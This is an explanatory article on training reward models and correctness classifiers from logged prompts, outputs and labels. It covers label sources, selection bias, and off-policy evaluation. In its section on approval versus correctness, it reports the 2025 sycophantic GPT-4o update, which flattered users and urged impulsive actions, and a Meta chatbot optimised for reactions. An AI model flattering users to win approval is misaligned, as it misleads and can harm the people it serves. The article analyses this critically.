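# Training reward models on logged prompts and correctness labels to select language-model outputs

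## What the log contains and how a reward model uses it

An organisation that runs a language model usually adds its own wording to a user's question, may choose among several models, and records each exchange. If it also records whether each reply was correct, engineers can train a second, usually much smaller model on these records to predict which attempts will succeed. They can then use the predictions to choose the wording, the model or the finished answer for a new question.

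The choice is worth making because the best option changes from question to question. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, give an example from Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged many models' replies to 183,000 prompts. Among six models from 2023 or earlier, the most successful had the best reply 31.9% of the time and the least successful 7.3%. An operator who always called the overall favourite would have missed the best available reply on more than two thirds of the prompts. (GPT-4 was both judge and contestant, and a version of it came first, so the exact shares deserve some suspicion.)

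### A log in miniature

A log record has four main parts. The query is a question or task from a user or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. The instruction is wording added to the query to tell the model how to answer, such as "Let's think step by step". The output is the text the model produced. The correctness label is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong; it may come from a program that compares the output with a known answer, from a judge, or from something the user did afterwards. Records often also include the model's name and the price of the call.

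The following log is invented. Its owner tried two instructions on each of three queries.

| Query | Instruction | Output | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pens are in 7 packs of 12? | Reply with a number only. | 84 | 1 |
| How many pens are in 7 packs of 12? | Let's think step by step. | 7 × 10 is 70 and 7 × 2 is 12, so 82. | 0 |
| A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How many minutes does it take? | Reply with a number only. | 175 | 0 |
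| A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How many minutes does it take? | Let's think step by step. | 20 minutes to 10:00, then 75 more, so 95. | 1 |
| A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | Reply with a number only. | 48 | 0 |
| A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | Let's think step by step. | $40 is 80% of the old price, so $50. | 1 |

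The log has an outcome for every option on every query, which is called full feedback. "Let's think step by step" is the better instruction overall because it gets two of the three queries right. Picking the better instruction for each query would get all three right.

Full grids like this one mostly come from benchmarking, where researchers run every option on every question because comparing the options is the whole purpose. A working system has no reason to answer the same user twice. It picks one instruction, sends one reply and moves on, and its log looks more like this:

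| Query | Instruction | Output | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many pens are in 7 packs of 12? | Reply with a number only. | 84 | 1 |
| A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How many minutes does it take? | Let's think step by step. | 20 minutes to 10:00, then 75 more, so 95. | 1 |
| A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? | Reply with a number only. | 48 | 0 |

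This is called partial feedback because the log records only the outcome of the option chosen. Computer scientists also call it bandit feedback, after the slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid. With N queries and K options, a full grid holds N × K outcomes and a partial log holds N. In the example, the missing half of the outcomes changes the success rates. "Reply with a number only" succeeds half the time in the log but a third of the time in the full grid, while "Let's think step by step" succeeds every time in the log but two thirds of the time in the full grid. The three logged rows also don't show that the other instruction would have led to a right answer on the coat question and a wrong one on the pens question.

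*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes logs of this kind as biased, because the options the old system favoured take up too many rows, and incomplete, because the options it did not choose have no recorded outcomes.

Much of the research on choosing among models has nevertheless assumed a full grid. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, point out that most routers (programs that send each query to one of several models) learn from labels for every candidate model, which a deployed system never collects. They trained their own router, BaRP, on benchmark logs with a score for every model, but hid all the scores except that of the model BaRP had just picked. On new questions from five familiar tasks, BaRP averaged 73.6%, against 70.9% for always calling the largest model and 63.7% for RouterDC, an earlier router that needs the full grid.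 The two routers also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding data helps, but BaRP's results do show that a useful router can learn from one outcome per query.

How much a learner loses from partial feedback depends on what it is free to do. Wei, Pal and colleagues analyse a system that routes each of T prompts to one of K models and can have replies checked for only m of the prompts. They measure regret, the total quality lost compared with always choosing the best model for each prompt. They assume that a model's expected quality is a linear function of d numerical features of the prompt. If each check covers all K models, the upper bound on their algorithm's regret grows as dT/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each check covers only the model that replied, the bound grows as dT√(K/m). With four models, the second bound is twice the first, and it takes four times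 as many checked prompts to make up the difference. Both cases then use the same number of labels, because checking all four models on one prompt takes four labels.

That penalty is mild, but it depends on the algorithm being able to choose which model to try next and which past replies to have checked. BaRP likewise picked its own options throughout training. The owner of a finished log can't make these choices and has to use whatever the past system chose. Many of the rows may also lack labels, because users generally do not evaluate the replies they get, as Wei, Pal and colleagues observe.

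### Why a learned score is needed

On a benchmark, a program can easily check whether an output is right by comparing it with the reference answer or, for computer code, by running tests. When people use the model, there is usually no reference answer. The user who asked about the coat didn't know what it had cost, so a system with the outputs "48" and "$50" has nothing to compare them with. Calling the model again with different instructions takes more compute and produces more answers without showing which is right.

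A reward model is a learned function that scores a candidate, meaning one of the options to choose among, with higher scores meant to indicate better results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a rule-based checker needs a problem with an accessible answer, whereas a reward model can score new questions and can work in fields where reference answers are missing, expensive or hard to verify. A checker that has the right answer can determine whether a candidate is correct, but a reward model only makes an estimate from regularities it learned in training, which may not hold for the next query. The survey reports that many existing reward models still do poorly when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes.

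A correctness classifier is a reward model trained to output the probability that a candidate is, or will lead to, a correct answer. It trains on the rows of the log and learns to predict the correctness label. For the coat question, it might return 0.35 for one instruction and 0.80 for the other. These scores are meant to be probabilities, so about 80% of the candidates that score 0.80 should turn out right. Scores from reward models that learn from comparisons between outputs don't have this meaning. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between these scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Such a model can therefore rank two bad answers without indicating that both are bad.

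Liu and colleagues note that reward models are often called verifiers. A classifier that judges a whole answer by its final result is commonly called an "outcome reward model", though according to Lambert, different authors have used that label for somewhat different designs.

### Selecting before and after generation

A system can consult a reward model at two moments, and the moment decides what the reward model has to go on.

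In selection before generation, the system has only the query, and the reward model estimates how likely each candidate instruction or model is to lead to a right answer. An engineer trains this classifier on the query, instruction and correctness label from each row of the log, and leaves out the output because none will exist when the classifier is used. The language model then runs once, with the highest-scoring instruction. In selection after generation, the system already has several finished outputs. The classifier trains on the query, output and label, so its score can depend on the arithmetic in the output. The system has to generate every output it compares, including those it discards.

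The gap in what the two can achieve is easy to state. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same instruction can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Write p(y | x, a) for the probability of output y given query x and option a, and let c(x, y) be 1 if y is a right answer to x and 0 otherwise. The best possible score before generation is then an average over everything the model might produce:

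s(x, a) = Σ p(y | x, a) · c(x, y), summed over all outputs y.

If "Let's think step by step" leads to a correct answer to the coat question in 70 of 100 runs, the best score a classifier can give before generation is 0.7 for every run. A classifier that scores the output after generation could ideally give 1 to the 70 correct answers and 0 to the other 30. Improving the first classifier can't close that gap, because the answer hasn't been generated when it assigns the score.

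*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of ways to choose among models, makes the same division and adds that many systems do both in sequence. They might choose a cheap model based on the query, check its reply, and pass the query to a stronger model if the reply looks doubtful. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) attempts a middle way, arguing that routers that look only at the query ignore the likely replies. Its router learns to predict an internal numerical representation of each model's reply and uses those predictions to choose a model without generating any text. This can improve a guess about what a model will tend to write, but it cannot reveal a mistake in a particular answer, because the model has not written one yet.

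### Best-of-n

The usual way to turn scores into a choice is best-of-n, which has three steps:

1. Take n candidates, either by listing n instructions or models or by having a language model generate n outputs.
2. Score each candidate with the reward model.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

Suppose a model has produced three answers to the coat question, $48, $50 and $32, and a correctness classifier scores them 0.22, 0.81 and 0.05. The system returns $50. If the classifier had scored $48 highest, the system would have returned that wrong answer, and no later step would have caught the error. Best-of-n can only choose among the candidates it receives, so if all three answers are wrong, it returns a wrong answer. When the candidates are instructions, the language model then answers the query using the highest-scoring instruction.

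Best-of-n selection predates the use of correctness labels. In 2020, Nichols and colleagues sampled several outputs for collaborative storytelling and ranked them, using a ranking learned from human workers' preferences. Correctness labels suit mathematics because answers are easy to check. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to pick out correct solutions to school problems from many that a model had generated. One reason their employer, OpenAI, gave for the method was that checking a solution is often simpler than producing one. In *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) selected among instructions instead of outputs, using training data left over from benchmarking.

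### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are better known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use the scores to change the language model itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established what became the standard method. They first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. Next they asked paid labellers to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and split each ranking into preference pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. They trained a reward model on these pairs to score the preferred output above the rejected one. Finally, they trained the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). They subtracted from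 the reward a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving away from the model they had started with.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs has moved from another. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. In RLHF, it is large when the new model often produces text that the old one would almost never have produced. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to keep the language model from over-optimising against the reward model, which means raising its score in ways that no longer reflect what the labellers wanted.

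Best-of-n involves no such training. As Lambert points out, it leaves the language model unmodified and uses extra computation when the query arrives. It still changes which outputs reach the user, and researchers can measure that shift in KL divergence too.

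## Turning logged interactions into correctness labels

The example log labels every output 1 or 0, as if someone had checked its arithmetic. In a real log, programs, judges and users supply the labels, and each makes different mistakes.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do the most harm, because the classifier learns the pattern. Scattered mistakes are easier to live with, at least in training. Engineers at Meta tested this for *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the company's social chatbots. Three people judged which of two replies was more engaging. The engineers trained one reward model only on unanimous verdicts and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. On test pairs where all three people agreed, the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, against 66.8% for an untrained baseline. When the test labels came from a single person, the baseline and the model trained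 on unanimous verdicts both scored 59.0%, so the benefit of training was invisible. An owner who can afford only a few careful labels should therefore spend them on the test set. (Engagement is a matter of taste, and the engineers warn that factual tasks may need stricter labels in training too.)

### Checks by a program

The most reliable labels come from a program that compares the output with a known answer. Exact match requires the same characters, while more elaborate checkers apply hand-written rules about which answers are equivalent. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and as few as 78%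 on a harder dataset. They were also more likely to reject right answers written by a stronger model.

Many of these answers differ from the reference only in form. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", and *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of an interval ending in "∞" where the reference has "+∞". The problem is worse when questions cover many subjects. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and it did worst on lists and free text.

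Such errors can distort comparisons between instructions. "Reply with a number only" produces outputs that a strict checker can match, while "Let's think step by step" produces sentences ending in "so $50". If the checker wrongly rejects some of those sentences, the second instruction will look worse than it is, and the classifier trained on these labels will be biased against it.

Nearly all the errors are among the outputs labelled 0, so an auditor should read a random sample of those outputs and count how many are right. Huang and colleagues automated part of this work by having a language model recheck only the rejected answers. The two checks together accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers, and over 98% of the answers they accepted were still right.

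The usual check for computer code is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Unit tests can pass wrong code or fail correct code. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. They re-ran 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. One task required the code to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 solutions passed without converting it.

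Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the same 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features missing from the description. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were flawless, about one in six of the 500 would have a serious flaw.

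An owner can audit tests by writing a few plausible but wrong solutions and checking whether any pass, then writing correct solutions that differ from the reference and checking whether any fail. Yu and colleagues used language models for both checks. Coding tools can also log whether developers merged a change and kept it, which provides a label based on real use rather than a test.

### A judge that sees the right answer

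When correct answers can take too many forms for rules to check, a language model can act as the judge. It is given the query, the reference answer and the output, and decides whether the output agrees with the reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. The model Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. A widely used rule-based checker scored 67.0% overall and close to 50% on multiple-choice and free-text answers.

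Yan and colleagues built a harder test from 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, only slightly above the 70.9% that a judge would have scored by rejecting everything, since 709 of the answers were wrong. The best judges reached 87.9%. Judges typically erred by marking an answer wrong because it listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

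A judge may also grade by what it learned in training instead of by the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with false ones and asked judges whether outputs matched them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the true references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges were especially likely to reject outputs that did match the false reference. This matters for logs because some true answers will contradict what the judge learned in training, such as a price that has since changed.

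To audit a judge, two people can independently label a random sample, with a third settling disagreements. Yan and colleagues used this labeling procedure to build their tests. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 1,000 answers and found a kappa of 0.93. Deliberately swapping a few references can also test whether the judge follows them.

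### Ratings

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji shows that a user liked or disliked a reply enough to react, but few users do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a heart emoji to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a classifier on a million replies, labeled 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, after raising the share of hearts to 10%. The zeros must include many good replies that nobody reacted to, since the lack of a reaction is closer to missing feedback than to a complaint.

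Across ten versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But the classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. Filtering these cases out of the training data made little difference.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes further patterns in thumbs-up data. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the classifier learned to favour wordy replies over questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when compliments and goodbyes are common. Approval rates differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could predict approval well just by recognising the task. The classifier also gave too much weight to how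 satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

An owner can audit ratings by taking rated replies to questions with known answers and counting how many thumbs-up replies are right and how many thumbs-down replies are wrong. Separate counts for each topic, for long and short replies, and for refusals are more useful than one overall figure, which could hide every pattern described here.

### Follow-up messages

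Users who never press a feedback button may still write "that's wrong" in their next message. A language model can read such messages and infer whether the user was satisfied. This produces far more labels than buttons do, but the model may misread the user, and the user may be mistaken or unreasonable.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations by hand. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.74 when choosing between positive feedback, negative feedback and none. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than this agreement would suggest. It found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained any. Liu, Zhang and Choi also noticed that some users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, to encourage it to go further.

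Whether the user replies at all is a cruder signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested several such signals for improving a chatbot. The version designed to get replies produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocative messages get more replies.

### The WildReward study

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to train a general reward model entirely on users' follow-up messages. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their logs. They first had the language model gpt-oss-120b classify the follow-ups in 10,000 exchanges. About 82% carried no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then read 200 of the exchanges and found that, of the follow-ups without clear feedback, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous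 reply and the other 14% were related questions that might reveal something about that reply.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat users, because they counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to choose the neutral category unless there was strong evidence for another.

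For the main dataset, they had gpt-oss-120b sort follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction:

| Level | What the user does | Example from the classifier's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | Criticises or rejects the reply | "You didn't answer my question." |
| Error correction | Points out a mistake or an omission | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| Neutral ambiguity | Gives no clear sign either way | "Okay, next question." |
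| Positive engagement | Builds on the reply with evident approval | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| Explicit satisfaction | Thanks the model or calls the problem solved | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The instructions make an odd exception for unclear user messages. In these cases, gpt-oss-120b may assess the reply itself and move a good one up to positive engagement or a poor one down to explicit rejection. Some labels may therefore reflect the judge's opinion rather than the user's.

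Positive examples were still scarce, so the researchers looked for more among the neutral ones. They reasoned that if a user was pleased with one reply, nearby replies on the same topic were probably good too. They relabelled a neutral example as positive if its query closely resembled another query within two turns that had received positive feedback. This added about 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase. The evidence for the rule is limited because the researchers checked it on only 20 examples, and it held for 90% of them.

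The last step corrected the labels of justified refusals. A user may complain when the model declines a dangerous request, and the refusal would then be labeled as bad. Gpt-oss-120b reviewed the negative examples to find refusals of harmful requests. This check fixed only about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset. But on a test where the right choice is to refuse a sensitive request, the smaller of the two WildReward models scored 90.4% with the check and 28.5% without it.

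However, adding the check lowered the score on harmless requests, where the right choice is a helpful reply, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The uncorrected model had learned to score an answer above a refusal for almost any request, while the corrected model too often scored the refusal higher. Scores for chat, mathematics and code changed by about one percentage point or less, so an overall average would have mostly hidden both problems.

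Peng and colleagues dropped the remaining neutral examples, which left about 186,000 examples. They trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the four remaining levels, using a loss that accounts for the order of the levels. The table compares the larger model with the best of eight older reward models on each benchmark. The older models mostly learned from large collections of preference pairs.

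| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

Older models score highest on five of the seven benchmarks. WildReward scores highest on the two most relevant to correctness. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style, and PPE correctness uses best-of-n selection on questions with objective answers. WildReward leads by only 1.2 percentage points on PPE correctness, but the result is still respectable for a model trained without human-annotated preference pairs.

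The number of users mattered as well as the number of examples. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, the sets with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. Complaints from many people presumably cover more kinds of error than complaints from a few heavy users.

WildReward's confidence was also fairly accurate. After the researchers adjusted the scores on half the data, its confidence in choices between two replies differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for the older model ArmoRM. On 948 held-out WildChat exchanges, WildReward was better than older models at distinguishing replies that pleased users from those that did not. That comparison gives WildReward an advantage, because the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as its training labels.

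Finally, the researchers used WildReward to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In the online version, the current model wrote eight replies to each prompt during training, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed the pair. This raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM scored the replies. With replies generated before training, the average reached only 58.6%. The largest gains came on two benchmarks where another language model judges writing and chat. On MATH-500, which has definite answers, the score rose from 49.6% to 51.6%.

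Anyone repeating this work should audit every category, including neutral, because missed feedback would end up there. Complaints need particular care. For the 948 test exchanges, two of the researchers read the negative examples and removed any that either thought reflected personal taste rather than a bad reply. The audit should also sample refusals separately, since a random check of a few hundred labels would probably contain only one or two of the errors that mattered so much here.

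### Why approval is not correctness

The person who asked about the coat might well thank a chatbot for a friendly explanation of why it had cost $48. A classifier trained on such thanks learns to predict what pleases users, which only partly overlaps with what is correct.

OpenAI encountered the difference with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on April 25, 2025 (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

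The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not blame this signal alone, and called it often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour more agreeable replies. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

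The same preference helped the update pass testing. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the update because of the users' positive reactions. A trial that measures users' approval is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because sycophantic responses tend to win approval.

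Controlled studies have found the same preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants in two studies rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, and trusted the sycophantic model more. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well on their heart classifier. The version pushed hardest towards hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Pushing too hard also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

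Approval data can still be useful: a thumbs-down is a good reason for a person to review a reply, and for creative writing, approval may be close to what the owner wants to predict. But the log should have separate columns for approval and correctness, and the test set for a correctness classifier should contain only labels that someone has checked against the facts.

### Preparing the records

Even with good labels, a classifier can score well on the test data by remembering records that were also in the training data. The owner should therefore delete the extra copy when the system logged the same run twice, and keep near-copies, such as the coat question with a different price, together in either the training data or the test data. Separate runs of the same query and instruction should stay, even if one gave a right answer and another a wrong one, because both records help to show how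 often that instruction works.

All records for a query, including its near-copies, should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the classifier could train on the coat question with one instruction and be tested on it with the other. It would then score well by remembering that the question is hard, which doesn't help with new questions. Messages from one conversation should stay together for the same reason.

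The test data should also come from a later period than the training data, because the owner will use the classifier on later data. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of test pairs from the September batch, but in only 57.2% from the October batch. On pairs from interactive conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Training on the October data raised the two October scores to 72.1% and 64.4%. A random split would have put data from both months in the training and test sets, which would have hidden the drop.

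Dates also matter for public benchmark questions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from memory. A model may therefore look more capable in a log of such questions than it will be on a user's new problem.

Each record needs the exact version of the model, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. A ChatGPT log from late April 2025 that recorded only "GPT-4o" would mix replies from the sycophantic version and the one before it. Each record also needs the version of the checker or judge, because changing it can change the labels. Yu and colleagues changed almost a fifth of the passing labels on SWE-bench Verified just by improving the tests.

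The last step is to remove inputs that reveal the outcome. A safe rule is to keep a field only if the system will know its value when it chooses. This excludes the user's follow-up message, the rating, the reference answer and the number of later retries. If the classifier chooses an instruction before generation, the rule also excludes the output's length, the response time and the final price of the call, because these depend on what the model wrote. If a classifier given only one seemingly harmless field predicts the label surprisingly well, the owner should check when the system recorded that field.

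## Correcting for outcomes the log does not show

A log can be incomplete even when its labels are accurate. Partial feedback leaves out the options that the system passed over, and many users give no feedback at all. These gaps matter because the missing outcomes usually differ from the recorded ones, since engineers have reasons for where they send a query and users have reasons for reacting. Sun and colleagues avoided the first gap by training on a full grid of benchmark results, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

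### How a log can favour the worse instruction

Suppose instruction A leads to right answers on 90% of easy queries and 50% of hard ones, and instruction B on 80% and 40%. A is ten points better on both. The engineers thought of A as the instruction for difficult problems, so their system picked it with a probability of 80% on hard queries and 20% on easy ones, and otherwise picked B. After 100 easy and 100 hard queries, with results exactly in line with these rates, the log looks like this:

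| Instruction | Easy queries | Hard queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 58 of 100 right (58%) |
| B | 64 of 80 right (80%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 72 of 100 right (72%) |

B appears 14 points better because it got most of the easy queries. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in comparing models. If a router sends the harder queries to a larger model, a simple comparison of logged results can make the larger model look worse.

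Inverse propensity weighting corrects the proportions by counting each row as one divided by its propensity, the probability with which the old system chose the option it did. A had a 20% chance of getting an easy query, so each of its easy rows counts five times, once for itself and four times for the easy queries that went to B. Each of its hard rows counts 1.25 times. A's weighted successes are 18 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 140 out of 200 queries, or 70%, and B's are 64 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 120, or 60%. These are the rates each instruction would have achieved on all 200 queries.

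### When a classifier corrects the log by itself

A correctness classifier may not need the weights if its input includes each query's difficulty. It would learn the four success rates in the table, and the number of rows for each rate would affect only how precisely it learned that rate. It would then score A above B on every query.

If the classifier can't distinguish easy queries from hard ones, it estimates 58% for A and 72% for B, picks B every time and gets 60% of the answers right when it could have got 70%. The weights of 5 and 1.25 still restore the right averages, even if the log has no column for difficulty, provided the system stored the propensity with each row. Storing the propensity at the time of choice adds one number per row, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

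A classifier can also have all the relevant inputs but be too simple to fit how they relate to correctness. It will then fit best where it has the most rows, which is where the old system chose the option most often. Multiplying each row's training loss by its inverse propensity makes the fit reflect all the queries instead.

Neither approach works when an option has no rows for some kind of query. If the old system had sent every easy query to B and every hard one to A, the log would show A right on 50 of 100 hard queries, each with a propensity of 1. Weighting would put A's success rate at 50 out of 200, or 25%, because the easy queries that A never received add no correct answers. A classifier would have to estimate A's results on easy queries from its results on hard ones, and might arrive at 50%, while the true rate is still 70%. Statisticians call the missing condition support, which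 means that the old system must have had some chance of choosing any option that the new one might choose. Routers with fixed rules often violate it. The usual remedy is to let the system choose at random for a small share of queries.

### Testing a new selection rule on an old log

The same arithmetic can estimate, before deployment, how well a new selection rule would have done on past queries. This is called off-policy evaluation. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes three ways to do it.

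Suppose the log has n rows, and row i holds a query xᵢ, the chosen option aᵢ and a correctness label cᵢ. Write q(a | x) for the propensity, which is the probability that the old system picks option a for query x. Write ŝ(x, a) for a classifier's estimate of the probability that a is correct for x, and π(x) for the option that the new rule picks. The term 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] equals 1 if the old system picked the same option as the new rule, and 0 otherwise.

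Direct regression averages the classifier's predictions for the options the new rule would pick:

V = (1/n) Σ ŝ(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

Inverse propensity weighting ignores the classifier and uses only the rows where the two systems agree:

V = (1/n) Σ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · cᵢ / q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The doubly robust estimator starts from the classifier's prediction and uses the agreeing rows to correct it:

V = (1/n) Σ { ŝ(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] · (cᵢ − ŝ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / q(aᵢ | xᵢ) }

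Direct regression depends on accurate predictions, even for options the old system rarely used. Weighting depends on accurate propensities and on support. When analysts must estimate the propensities from the log, all three methods also assume that, among queries with the same recorded features, the old system's choice was unrelated to which option would succeed.

The main weakness of weighting is its variance. Suppose one new rule for the example log uses A for easy queries and B for hard ones, and another does the reverse. Both have a true success rate of 65%, which weighting estimates correctly from this log. But the old system chose the same option as the first rule on only 40 of the 200 rows, and the same option as the second on 160. Over repeated logs of this size, the estimate for the first rule would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 for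 the second. Smaller propensities make the estimate much noisier. If an option had a propensity of 1%, a single right answer in a 200-row log would raise the estimate by 50 points.

The doubly robust estimator reduces this variance because it weights only the classifier's errors, which are usually smaller than the labels. With accurate predictions, the standard error for the first rule would fall from 12 points to about 7. The estimator can also correct for a poor classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier predicts 58% for A on every query and the new rule always uses A. On easy queries, A got 18 right, 6.4 more than the predicted 11.6, and weighting this excess by 5 adds 32 correct answers. On hard queries, A got 40 right, 6.4 fewer than the predicted 46.4, and weighting this shortfall by 1.25 subtracts 8. The net correction is 24 out of 200 queries, or 12 points, which raises the estimate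 from 58% to 70%.

The estimator is called doubly robust because either accurate predictions or accurate propensities are enough to remove the bias. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors. Suppose the classifier's predictions are 10 points too high everywhere, the true propensities are 10% below the estimated ones, and the true success rate is 70%. By the formulas of Dudík and colleagues, direct regression is then off by 10 points, weighting by 7, and the doubly robust estimator by 1.

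They tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets, revealing the result of only one randomly chosen answer for each example. Direct regression had by far the largest bias because its linear model fitted the data badly. Weighting and the doubly robust method had essentially no bias because the propensities were known exactly, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones. The test favoured weighting, since few real logs come from a uniform random choice.

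Practitioners can also reduce the effect of large weights by capping them, which brings back some bias, or by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If A had by chance received 25 easy queries instead of 20 and answered 23 correctly, plain weighting would put its success rate on the 100 easy queries at 115%. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 92%. Fitting the classifier and the propensities on one part of the log and estimating the new rule's value on another reduces bias from overfitting, as *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes.

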